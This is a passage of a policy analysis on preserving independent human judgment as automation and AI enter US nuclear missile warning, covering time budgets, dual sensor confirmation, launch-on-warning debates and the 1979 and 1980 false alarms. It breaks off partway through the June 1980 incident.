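# Preserving Independent Human Judgment in Automated Nuclear Warning and Assessment

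## Which human judgments does a nuclear attack assessment depend on?

A nuclear attack assessment is a judgment about whether a detected event is a real attack and, if so, who launched it, what it is aimed at and how large it is. In the United States, several people contribute to this judgment in turn. They work within nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, inform leaders, and carry and authenticate nuclear orders. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer by Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, cites estimates that NC3 includes more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and would have to base that decision on information from these systems and their operators.

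Much of the equipment dates from the Cold War, and the US armed forces are replacing it with systems that automate more of the work. Public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) in this field has mostly been about the launch order. John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, argues that this focus hides a harder problem, which is that software shapes the information that reaches leaders (Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*).

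Most public information about these procedures is American, and some of it is old. The most detailed description is a September 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is in charge of US nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy in 2018, and its director explains it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026). He cautions that STRATCOM may since have replaced the instruction, though he thinks the basic design still holds.

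### Warning from sensors and warning from intelligence

Tactical warning comes from satellite or radar sensors that have detected missiles in flight, and people have only minutes to deal with it. Strategic warning comes from intelligence analysts, who conclude over hours, days or weeks that an adversary may be preparing to attack. Writers use the terms loosely. STRATCOM's definition of strategic warning covers notice of anything from minutes to days or longer, and Saltini and colleagues apply the phrase to the sensor network.

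An intelligence analyst has to infer intentions from incomplete evidence. *On the Precipice*, a report by the space-policy scholar Peter Hays for the Federation of American Scientists (Hays 2026), describes a scenario in which Russia has raised the alert level of its strategic forces and dispersed its mobile missiles. US satellites pick up ambiguous heat signatures, but nobody has launched anything. Analysts can debate what this evidence means, ask for more intelligence and change their minds. A missile warning crew has to answer a narrower question, whether a particular signal is a missile and where it is going, with very little time for debate.

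Hensley, Caviness and colleagues (2015) held in *Understanding the Indications and Warning Efforts of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense* that defending US territory requires fusing the two kinds of warning. But fusing them can let a mistaken intelligence judgment affect how people read later sensor data. A commander who has read for a week that an attack is likely will probably interpret a doubtful radar track differently from one who has not.

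### From the sensor to the president

STRATCOM divides tactical warning into three tasks. Detection means picking a launch or nuclear explosion out of background noise such as aurora and solar glare. Discrimination means working out whether the event threatens US interests, and notification means sending the result to command centers. STRATCOM acknowledged in an instruction that operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but cannot reduce it to zero.

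The first sign of an attack would probably come from the Space-Based Infrared System, a set of satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines. Their data go to a control station at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, where the 2nd and 11th Space Warning Squadrons work with reservists from the 8th. Rule-based programs first identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation, according to Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. The crew decides whether the heat came from a missile or another source, such as a jet on afterburner. They also decide what type of missile it is and whether to release a report.

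The BBC's *'Sparring in space'* reports that journalists the Space Force let into the Buckley operations room heard one person call out "Launch Yemen!" and the others repeat it in unison. The repetition keeps everyone working on the same event, but it also means that most of the crew hears someone else's conclusion before reaching their own.

Under the 2011 instruction, one operator could release a warning of a regional ("theater") missile. In peacetime, the operator had to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, but a site commander could drop the second action in a crisis. Requiring two actions guards against an accidental release but does little against a misjudgment. For nuclear execution orders, Hays describes a stricter rule, under which two authorized operators must independently confirm and act.

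Next, ground radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, North Dakota, Greenland and England can detect a missile once it has climbed into view. Computers calculate the track, the likely impact point and the time remaining, but the radar crew has to judge whether the object is a weapon at all. On October 3, 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, registered an incoming space object as a submarine-launched missile, and the report led to an emergency conference, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. US practice is to look for agreement between satellites and radar before treating a warning as confirmed, a principle called dual phenomenology.

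Reports from both kinds of sensor reach the Missile Warning Center at Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. Software there matches satellite detections with radar tracks and deletes duplicate messages, which are common because each report travels by more than one path. The people on duty decide whether the data are real. For theater launches, STRATCOM told them to report a worst case and identify anything they knew to be false. If the computers or data lines fail, the sensor units read their data to the center by voice.

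NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defense command, assesses whether North America is under attack. Its commander validates and characterizes the warning, then tells both governments whether NORAD believes an attack is under way. The 2011 instruction labels such events "assessed as YES". According to *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the NORAD Command Director on duty responded to a launch report by immediately contacting the sensor sites, then told a conference of command posts whether the missile threatened North America. Contacting the sites let the director get evidence from a person at the sensor as well as from a display in Colorado. No public description assigns this assessment to software. If the responsible command cannot make an assessment, STRATCOM takes over.

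Meanwhile, the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon runs a series of conference calls. A missile display conference is routine. A threat assessment conference means somebody has found the event worrying, and a missile attack conference brings in the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. People decide whether to move from one level to the next, and in the past they have mostly decided against it. Hayes reproduces figures from a 1985 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School showing that routine conferences more than doubled between the late 1970s and early 1980s and conferences to evaluate possible threats rose fourfold, yet only six events led to a threat assessment conference. He found no comparable current figures publicly available.

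Other people have settled most of the factual questions by the time the president joins. At that point, perhaps 15 to 30 minutes remain before an intercontinental missile lands, and less time for a missile fired from a submarine. The president chooses whether and how to respond. Decision software in the command centers presents the options and their consequences.

### What the military has fielded and what it plans

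The largest change already in service is the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), a new ground system for the infrared satellites. DefenseScoop's *Space Force embraces incremental approach to fielding new missile warning ground segment* reported in March 2025 that the Space Force had split the troubled program into four parts. The basic framework of hardware and operating system arrived in April 2024, and the three Buckley squadrons were using it. The command-and-control part had not yet been delivered.

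Mission data processing, the software that turns satellite signals into something a crew can assess, is the part that bears most on judgment. The 11th Space Warning Squadron accepted it for operations on September 23, 2025, according to the U.S. Space Force's announcement, *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery*. In it, the Space Force promises greater speed, accuracy and automation but gives no figures and does not mention machine learning. NORAD has also used Pathfinder, a tool that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture.

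Publicly known machine learning for rejecting false missile tracks is less developed. Northrop Grumman was developing such software for the Space Force in 2024, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile.

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for AI software that would combine video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated account of space and missile threats. Its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* solicitation requires the software to display data within five seconds of their arrival, with a goal of two seconds. The software was only planned at that point, and companies had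 until September 24 to respond. It has no stated nuclear role, but Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, places it in the context of missile defense, where operators face short timelines and unclear data.

The requested software would combine sensor data and intelligence reporting before a person has assessed either one, which would bring tactical and strategic warning together in a single product. Its alerts, each with a confidence score, must work with an analyst taking part in the process, with a person supervising it, or with full automation. The office did not specify how much judgment people would keep, but it did ask for transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from. Without these, nobody could check an alert in any of the three arrangements.

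Experts disagree about how far AI has entered NC3. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues had judged that such integration was very probably under way. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as AI, since Mishra and Reiner include decades-old launch-detection rules, and much of the rest is hard to settle because the relevant information is classified.

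### The case for automation

The warning chain now handles far more work than it once did. During one recent commander's tenure, the Missile Warning Center processed more than 7,700 missile events and 190 space launches amid a 76 percent surge in operations, according to *Missile Warning Center Passes the Watch in Change of Command Ceremony* from DVIDS, the US military's media service. A quiet shift at Buckley brings between six and 20 missiles, Hayes notes, while current wars can produce hundreds in a day. Many of the people watching are very junior, and a crew chief in the 11th squadron said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Unit that Tracked Iranian Missiles Earns New Honor* that for many of them this was their first responsibility after high school. Keeping software away from crews this busy and junior would not improve their judgment.

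Automation could also remove some causes of false alarms. Software can compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. It can also look for odd readings that point to a failing sensor, which Agahi considers especially useful because technical faults caused several past nuclear false alarms. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describe false warnings of Soviet attack that NORAD computers sent in 1979 and 1980. Worn-out chips were among the causes, and monitoring software might well catch such a fault before anyone convened a conference.

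Human judgment also depends on having enough time. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Iran to Golden Dome*, officers name the speed of processing, confirming and passing on warnings as one of the biggest hurdles. Hays says that if AI were correctly designed and operated, and made warning data clearer and more certain, more officials could confer for longer before the president had to choose. Automating the early steps would then leave more time for deliberation, but nothing guarantees that commanders would use it that way.

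There is little published evidence of the gains. The 11th squadron reported a 69 percent increase in on-time warning, but the figure comes from the squadron's own awards package. It also covers all of the squadron's work, so it cannot show how much any particular software contributed.

If a filter is set to reject more false tracks, at some point it will also reject a real one. Somebody has to choose the setting, and that choice reflects policy. Theater commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed, whereas STRATCOM wants strategic warnings to be unambiguous. With machine learning, engineers and program managers make much of this choice months or years before the event, and the crew on shift inherits it. New sensors raise a similar problem. Hays asks how officials should weigh data from large new satellite constellations that, unlike the existing infrared satellites, are not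 certified for nuclear use. Software that combines data from both has to give each a weight, even if no commander has ever considered the question.

### Dispersed judgment and how it fails

Under dispersed judgment, several people at different posts assess the evidence, and each can stop or qualify a conclusion. For example, a satellite crew reports a launch as valid, but a NORAD director who has contacted the radar sites tells the conference that NORAD does not believe the report, and the alarm ends. The present chain works partly this way. Hayes recalls that specialists in the 1980s were reassured by the loose connections between regional commands, because an error in one would fade before it spread. He fears that today's more centralized system would spread and amplify such an error.

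Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it does not flag, despite contrary evidence. For example, an operator might confirm a track that the computer has marked as a missile even though the radar that should detect it shows nothing. Shanahan expects the tendency to be strongest under time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress, which are typical of a nuclear alert.

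Common-mode failure occurs when one cause makes supposedly separate safeguards fail at the same time. On November 9, 1979, a computer test at NORAD made a full-scale Soviet attack appear on screens at several command posts at once. The warning therefore did not look like a local glitch, as Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Officers in different places could compare screens and find that they agreed, but this did not confirm an attack because the same test had produced every display.

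Adding reviewers helps very little once they share a source of error, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose three people review each alarm, and each would wrongly accept one false alarm in ten. If their errors are independent, all three accept the same false alarm with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Now suppose that for one false alarm in 20, their shared software makes the event look so convincing that all three accept it. The probability rises to 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001), about 0.051, or roughly one in 20. A fourth reviewer with the same software lowers it only to about 0.0501.

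For the same reason, a human making the final decision cannot replace human judgment earlier in the warning chain. In a 2025 statement quoted by Mishra and Reiner, STRATCOM promises to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing the president's nuclear decisions or carrying them out. This appears to cover the warning chain, but it does not specify how many people must be involved, at which posts, or whether they must reach their views separately. A president on a conference call receives conclusions. If the satellite crew, the Missile Warning Center and NORAD have all relied on the same faulty output, the president hears three confirmations and has no way to discover that they share a source. Shanahan adds that leaders may not know AI has shaped their picture of events, and that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask.

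A president can still doubt a warning on other grounds. An all-out attack during a calm week is implausible, and a leader may see that better than a sensor crew can. Agahi similarly argues that deciding whether a detected launch is a genuine threat takes an understanding of politics that AI systems may lack. But the president's doubt is useful only if someone lower down can recheck the evidence and resolve it in the time left.

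### Four proposals

Shanahan's own remedies would mostly give leaders more information. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, along with detailed studies and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Leaders would then know where a machine had influenced a conclusion, but they would still lack a second human conclusion to compare it with. Four organizational measures, most of them from outside the nuclear field, might provide one.

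A parallel analyst cell is a team that separately assesses the same question as another team and reports before seeing that team's answer. The idea comes from intelligence work, where agencies have sometimes assigned competing teams to one problem. No named person or group appears to have advocated using it for nuclear warning. It suits strategic warning, which unfolds over days and weeks, much better than the assessment of a missile already in flight.

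A dissent channel is a formal, protected route for sending a disagreement to senior officials. The best-known example is the one the US State Department set up for its diplomats in 1971. The idea of using one in nuclear warning is also borrowed from another field and has no identifiable sponsor.

Re-derivation means reaching a key judgment, such as "this is an attack", a second time from the underlying evidence, without relying on the machine's conclusion. Nuclear sources give this practice some support. Agahi warns against relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence, and cites a conventional case, the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. The warning does not include a procedure. The NORAD director's contact with the sensor sites, as *Defensive Watch* described it in 1985, comes closer to one.

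A staffing floor is a binding minimum number of qualified people on duty or assigned to a unit. US regulators set such minimums for the control rooms of nuclear power reactors. Warning centers could have them by analogy, though no one appears to have formally proposed this. Crews at the warning posts are already small. The early-warning radar in Greenland has a crew of three, according to a video caption in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury* collection, and no public rule appears to prevent a future budget from cutting it to two.

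## How much time do human checks have?

The time for human checks depends on the kind of attack and on whether the president wants to respond before it lands. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. To launch on warning, which means launching nuclear forces after warning of an attack but before its weapons land, the president has to give the order several minutes before the end of the flight. A president who is willing to wait may have hours or days, if leaders, communications and some weapons survive.

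### A time budget for two attacks

Official figures for how many minutes each step takes do not appear to be public. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, describes the steps without timing them. Any public estimate of these times therefore has to combine figures that differ in age and quality.

The clearest detection figures are for Chinese satellites, which can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command center within three to four minutes, according to the Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025). US sensors may be quicker. Detection takes three seconds in the scenario of Annie Jacobsen's 2024 book *Nuclear War*, according to a commentary in New Politics. But a sensor registers heat well before a crew has validated a report, so four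 minutes is a reasonable allowance for the United States too.

The time needed to launch missiles also reduces the time available for human checks. Andrew Brown, in a brief for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, puts the launch process for US ICBMs at two minutes. A 1975 report by the research organization RAND, published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. The longer figure includes the climb, which matters because an incoming warhead's explosion could still endanger a missile that has just left its silo.

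A submarine-launched missile may arrive 10 to 15 minutes after launch. This is a common rough estimate, and the actual time depends on how close the submarine is to its target. If the alert comes four minutes after launch, about 6 to 11 minutes remain before impact.

| | ICBM, 30-minute flight | Submarine missile, 15-minute flight | Submarine missile, 10-minute flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert reaches a command center | Minute 4 | Minute 4 | Minute 4 |
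| Latest useful order if launch takes 7 minutes | Minute 23 | Minute 8 | Minute 3 |
| Time between alert and order | 19 minutes | 4 minutes | None |
| Latest useful order if launch takes 2 minutes | Minute 28 | Minute 13 | Minute 8 |
| Time between alert and order | 24 minutes | 9 minutes | 4 minutes |

In the ICBM case, there are 19 to 24 minutes for radar confirmation, NORAD's assessment, convening an emergency conference, the briefing and the decision. At the conference, advisers would describe the possible attack and the STRATCOM commander would explain the president's options, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

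Estimates of the president's share of this time differ widely:

- Global Zero, a disarmament group, estimated at most 12 minutes in a 2012 report that Brown cites.
- Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a disarmament specialist at Princeton, estimated at most 10 minutes, as The Japan Times (2017) reported. Blair co-founded Global Zero, so these two figures are not independent.
- The New Politics commentary gives six minutes in its title.
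- Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives two to three minutes at best.

Global Zero's figure leaves 7 to 12 minutes for everyone who acts between the alert and the president's decision. Blair's leaves 9 to 14 minutes, and Lewis's leaves 16 to 22. The figures may differ partly in whether they include the briefing in the president's time.

Even the longer allowances leave little time for each step. If nine minutes had to cover radar confirmation, assessment, the conference call and the briefing, each would get a little over two minutes on average. Some of the nine minutes would pass before the missile climbed into radar view. The president may also be asleep or traveling.

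In the submarine case, people have between zero and nine minutes for the same work, which is too short for a full conference followed by deliberation. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack aimed at national leaders the most worrying threat for decision time. In such an attack, extra minutes of warning might go to moving the president to safety. A president who trusts that a successor could still reach the forces has less reason to order a launch in those minutes, so communications that survive the attack are more useful here than a faster review.

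### Which checks fit

The most thorough checks on a tactical warning have to happen before the alert. Crews can practice with ambiguous data, and engineers can test software on simulated attacks and known false alarms. Commanders can also agree on thresholds, such as what to report when the satellite crew is confident and the radar crew is not, so that the two crews don't have to settle the question during an attack.

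The president's advisers need practice too. Chambers and colleagues found that most of the people likely to take part had very little exposure to the process. They suggest annual exercises, in which a former elected official could play the president, and a handbook on how to gather information and make decisions in a conflict with each nuclear-armed adversary. They acknowledge that an official who attends only one exercise may rely on it too heavily in a real crisis.

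A few checks fit into seconds or minutes. A second officer can record a confidence rating, such as "high", "low" or "cannot tell", before hearing the first officer's. This adds little time if the two work in parallel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each needs 60 seconds to assess an event and comparing answers takes 10. They finish in 70 seconds if they work in parallel, but in 130 if the second waits for the first to finish. Someone also has to decide beforehand how to handle a disagreement, for example by sending the report forward marked as disputed.

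There can also be time to telephone a sensor site if the line is already open and the question is short. A call is most useful when it provides information missing from the shared display, such as whether the site is running a test. Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken NORAD's 1979 test for a real attack. Realistic test data are designed to look like an attack, so recognizing the error required information from outside the sensors.

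A missile's flight time is too short for alternative analysis, in which analysts develop and test a competing explanation. It is also too short for a full re-derivation, if that means going back through intercepts, images and source reports. Both belong in strategic warning, and they could also be useful after an adversary had used a few nuclear weapons in a regional war. Chambers and colleagues consider this the most likely of the extreme situations in which a president would think about a prompt nuclear response, and they expect the pressure to build over hours or a few days. They regard a massive attack on US nuclear forces as the least likely.

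Slow checks still affect the fast ones because a mistaken intelligence judgment can influence how sensor data is interpreted. Such a judgment should be challenged in the days before an alert. Chambers and colleagues report that US agencies monitored the routine behavior of Soviet nuclear forces daily during the Cold War, but that this capability had since declined. They want to rebuild it, and argue that a false positive would do limited harm because it would trigger planning, not a launch. The harm would probably be limited at first, but could be greater if nobody has corrected the mistake by the time an alert arrives.

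### Does AI give leaders more time?

Faster processing could give the president longer to think, as supporters of automation hope, but the time budget limits the gain. If software cut the alert from four minutes to two, it would free two minutes without changing the missile's flight time. Chambers and colleagues estimated that even perfect detection would gain only seconds or minutes. They thought the relatively low value of extra warning time was a reason to prioritize reducing false alarms over speed.

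Any larger saving would have to come from the 7 to 22 minutes in which people confirm, assess, confer and brief. Software could shorten the clerical parts of this work without much loss, for example by assembling the conference faster or showing the president a clear picture instead of a spoken description. The US Air Force was already leading development of such a display in 2019. But the same minutes include the second officer's rating and the call to the sensor site. Automation that saved time by removing these checks would give the president longer to consider a less reliable report.

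The opposing argument is that faster procedures will use up whatever time AI saves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarizes a February 2025 workshop where some of the 30 participants thought a longer decision window would be beneficial. There was also concern that AI analysis would encourage leaders to decide faster and so speed up a conflict. Kimball (2026) predicts more firmly, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, that AI-enabled warfare will shorten the time for meaningful human judgment. He notes that the Pentagon wants AI to provide a "decision advantage".

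No published test establishes whether AI would give people more time to decide. The workshop report says this promise has not been tested against other ways of gaining time, such as changes in doctrine or organization, and that the US government has no agreed measures for comparing them. Practical experience is also limited. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that in June 2026, AI in US nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to other military uses.

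Judging by the time budget, which side is right appears to depend on how the president and commanders use any time that software saves. In an ICBM attack, the latest useful order comes at about minute 23 to 28, however fast the staff work. Software that moved the briefing from minute 15 to minute 10 would give the president five more minutes, but that time could easily be lost if anyone treated the earlier briefing as a reason to decide earlier. Commanders could protect the extra time by telling the president the latest useful time for an order and continuing to check the warning until then. Lin adds that AI might resolve conflicting signals faster in some circumstances and produce more false signs of attack in others, which would also take up time.

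### The dispute over launch on warning

The United States has considered launching on warning since the 1960s. A 1968 history by Strategic Air Command, which then controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, suggested that firing on warning was "the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at US ICBM sites. The option entered official war plans and policy under Presidents Carter and Reagan, according to the National Security Archive. Officials often call it "launch under attack".

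Its critics argue that there is no time for real deliberation. In Blair's account the president has 10 minutes, and in Lewis's two to three, to judge the evidence, hear unfamiliar options and make an irreversible choice. Lewis emphasizes that nobody could countermand the order if the warning later turned out to be false. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* (2016), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes Michael Hayden, a retired general and former CIA director, as saying that the system "is not designed to debate the decision".

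Defenders reply that no president has to use the option. Chambers and colleagues write that a president can always wait for more information, and that several administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning for deterrence. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, and bombers can take off if there is enough warning. Only missiles in silos must either launch or stay where they are. An attack on a few silos would leave hundreds of other missiles, so the pressure to launch would be strong only in a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed.

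They also argue that the option protects the silo missiles by making an attack on them less attractive, because Russia could not count on destroying them in the ground and would have to fear a large US response within minutes. They point out that officials recognized every past false missile warning as false before it led to a presidential decision about nuclear use. They consider a massive launch in response to no attack extremely unlikely.

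The two sides disagree less about how much time a president would have than about how a president would behave. The president is formally free to wait, but may not feel free after hearing that hundreds of missiles will be lost in eight minutes. The deterrent effect depends on Russia believing that the president might not wait. The good record with false alarms is reassuring, but it comes from people using older equipment, and it cannot show how well crews would question a newer system that was usually right.

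Chambers and colleagues recommend that the conference procedure not push the president toward a decision, and report that staff had already made its scripts more conversational and less like an interrogation. This change is modest, but it is one of the few that could help while a missile is in flight.

### Proposals to gain time

Under one proposal, the president could order a launch during an apparent attack, but the order would take effect only after nuclear weapons had detonated on US territory. A false alarm produces no detonations, so a mistaken order would not start a war. The United States already has a detonation detection system that could help confirm the attack. The president would still have only minutes to decide if an attack on the capital seemed likely. The attack might also destroy many missiles in their silos. The order would have to reach the surviving forces after the explosions,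 and detonations alone would not prove who had attacked.

Brown would allow much more time. He suggests that the president instruct the military to plan and practice on the assumption that it will wait days or longer before any retaliation. Submarines would stay on alert to give the president time to confirm that an attack had occurred, how large it was and where it came from. Re-derivation and alternative analysis could then inform the decision to retaliate. The plan depends heavily on submarines and communications surviving, and it does not forbid keeping other forces on alert.

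De-alerting would make a quick launch physically impossible. Crews could pin open safety switches in missile silos, cover the silos with soil or store the warheads elsewhere. Opponents worry that in a crisis each side might race to make its missiles ready again and fear an attack before it had finished. The Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy rejected lower alert rates for this reason. Chambers and colleagues agree, and add that crews who no longer trained for daily readiness would lose proficiency. They see more merit in a joint arrangement with Russia, but say Russia has shown little interest.

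The government could also change the nuclear forces that create the deadline. Mobile ICBMs would be harder to destroy, so a president would have less reason to launch them early. The Obama administration considered them but chose to replace the existing Minuteman missiles instead. Lin observes that getting rid of silo missiles would obviously reduce the danger from a false warning, but he takes no position on whether to do it. Chambers and colleagues object that without silo missiles, an attacker could destroy much of the remaining force by hitting a small set of bases, rather than hundreds of silos spread over thousands of square miles.

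Their own priorities are better-prepared advisers, communications that survive an attack, and earlier intelligence warning. These would be less politically contentious than changing the forces, but they do not extend the deadline. Kimball goes further and wants nuclear-armed states to take concrete steps away from plans for prompt retaliation. Once missiles were in flight, only a change of that kind would allow time for checks that take more than a few minutes.

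### China's move toward launch on warning

China appears to be moving toward launch on warning, a posture that critics want the United States to abandon. In December 2025, the Department of Defense judged that China had probably made progress during 2024 on a similar capability, which the department calls "early warning counterstrike". It expects China to refine and practice this capability for the rest of the decade.

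The evidence includes two more satellites, launched in 2024 and early 2025, that probably carry infrared sensors. Large ground radars can probably corroborate their alerts. In December 2024, Chinese forces launched several ICBMs in quick succession from a training center. They have also probably loaded missiles into more than 100 silos at three missile fields. China's official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first. Launching on a correct warning need not violate that policy, but a false warning could lead China to violate it by accident.

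*Launch on warning* (Gorgoń, 2026) argues that China's sensors and chain of command reveal more about its doctrine than its number of warheads does. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that number at about 600, close to the Pentagon's figure. A country that plans to absorb an attack before responding can investigate a doubtful alert for hours. If China comes to rely on launching before an attack lands, its officers will also have to fit their checks into minutes. China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Lin cautions that such commitments leave unclear whether people must also assess the warning.

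## How well does confirmation by two kinds of sensor work?

Dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming satellite warnings with radar, relies on the two kinds of sensor detecting different physical effects. Something that causes a false alarm in one is therefore unlikely to cause one in the other. For example, sunlight on a high cloud can look like a rocket engine to an infrared satellite, but it gives a warning radar nothing to track.

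For decades, the US military has designed its warning system to confirm attacks with two kinds of sensor. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, called this a "fundamental and critical design feature" after investigating a series of false alarms. Hayes explains that STRATCOM's 2011 instruction defines "warning coverage" as the ability to detect ICBM and submarine launches with both kinds of sensor. Each kind rates green if it covers at least 75 percent of the threat area and red if it covers less than 25 percent. This standard applies to equipment, and no public rule appears to forbid commanders from declaring an attack before both kinds of sensor agree.

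### What each sensor sees, and when

Infrared satellites detect heat, so they can follow a missile only while its engine burns. Radar tracks the missile itself, but only after it rises above the radar's horizon.

Hart and Goldwater describe the likely sequence of detections in a large attack. The satellites would detect all the launches almost at once. Coastal radars would pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and the northern radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) would pick up ICBMs several minutes later.

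The National Security Archive puts the warning time for an ICBM attack at 25 to 30 minutes from Cold War satellites and about 15 minutes from BMEWS radars. A satellite report could therefore go unconfirmed for 10 to 15 minutes. If radar confirmation came halfway through a 30-minute flight, the president would have about 8 to 13 minutes left before the last useful moment to order a launch. The curve of the Earth causes much of this delay, so better radars at the same sites could not remove it.

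The lack of a radar detection is not evidence of a false alarm until a missile could have risen into the radar's view. An officer would be wrong to be reassured by a blank radar screen six minutes after a reported ICBM launch. At 20 minutes, a blank screen would be strong evidence of a false alarm, provided the radar was working.

For regional warning, STRATCOM wants two infrared satellites to view the same plume from different angles, which it calls stereo coverage. This helps crews locate and identify a missile, but it does not replace confirmation by a second kind of sensor, because one misleading source of heat could fool both satellites.

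### How much a second sensor adds

An example with invented numbers shows why independence matters. Assume the chance of an attack at a given moment is 1 in 100,000. Each sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm 0.1 percent of the time when there is no attack.

In 100 million such moments there would be 1,000 attacks, and the first sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also give about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of its alarms would be real. An independent second sensor would confirm 980 of those 990 attacks but only about 100 of the false alarms. An alarm from both would have a 91 percent chance of being real.

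If shared software made the second sensor repeat 10 percent of the first one's false alarms, more than 10,000 false alarms would appear on both. The chance that a confirmed alarm is real would then drop to 9 percent.

| | Real attacks reported | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 990 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 980 | 100 | 91% |
| Two sensors, 1% of false alarms shared | 980 | 1,100 | 47% |
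| Two sensors, 10% of false alarms shared | 980 | 10,090 | 9% |

Let *p* be the prior chance of attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. If two independent sensors both report an attack, the probability that it is real is *pd*² / (*pd*² + (1 − *p*)*f*²). If the second sensor repeats a share *s* of the first one's false alarms, *f*(*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*) replaces *f*². Because *f* is so small, even a small *s* can make shared false alarms more common than coincidental ones.

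The second sensor is also useful when it does not confirm the first. If the first sensor reports an attack and an independent radar that should detect it does not, the chance of a real attack falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

How much confidence a warning deserves also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. In a crisis, officers might put that prior chance at 1 in 1,000, and a positive report from one sensor would then raise it to about 50 percent. A crew could reasonably doubt the same report in a calm week. Waiting for radar therefore matters most in a crisis, when the pressure to act is greatest.

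### November 1979: every screen agreed

In the false alarm of November 9, 1979, the command posts' screens matched one another but not the sensor data. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an investigation by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, attributes the alarm to test data that had entered the live warning computers. Wright says a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive calls the tape story a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger, wrote in 1980 that tests could not reproduce the exact failure, and that human error, computer error or both might have caused it.

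Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, gave the fullest account of the next few minutes in a memo to President Carter. Odom forwarded the memo to the president's national security adviser in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. The computers automatically sent the warning to other command centers, and an officer at the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference.

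The Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC) also received some data directly from the sensors. Within 60 seconds, officers at both places had noticed contradictions, and NORAD staff began to see them at about the same time. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars were also working and showed no submarine-launched missiles. Wright adds that the warning center communicated with the radar sites, which were detecting no attack.

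The conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes, according to Harold Brown. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. In a submarine attack, either delay could use up most or all of the time for a decision.

By then ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, the latter without the president. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces went on higher alert. Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, whereas Harold Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered nuclear forces to a higher alert. Brown had better access to the records, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

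NORAD then built a separate $16 million test center so that engineers would no longer test software on the live system. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the incident but was turned down for lack of funds.

### June 1980: every screen was different

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on June 3, 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The display then cleared.

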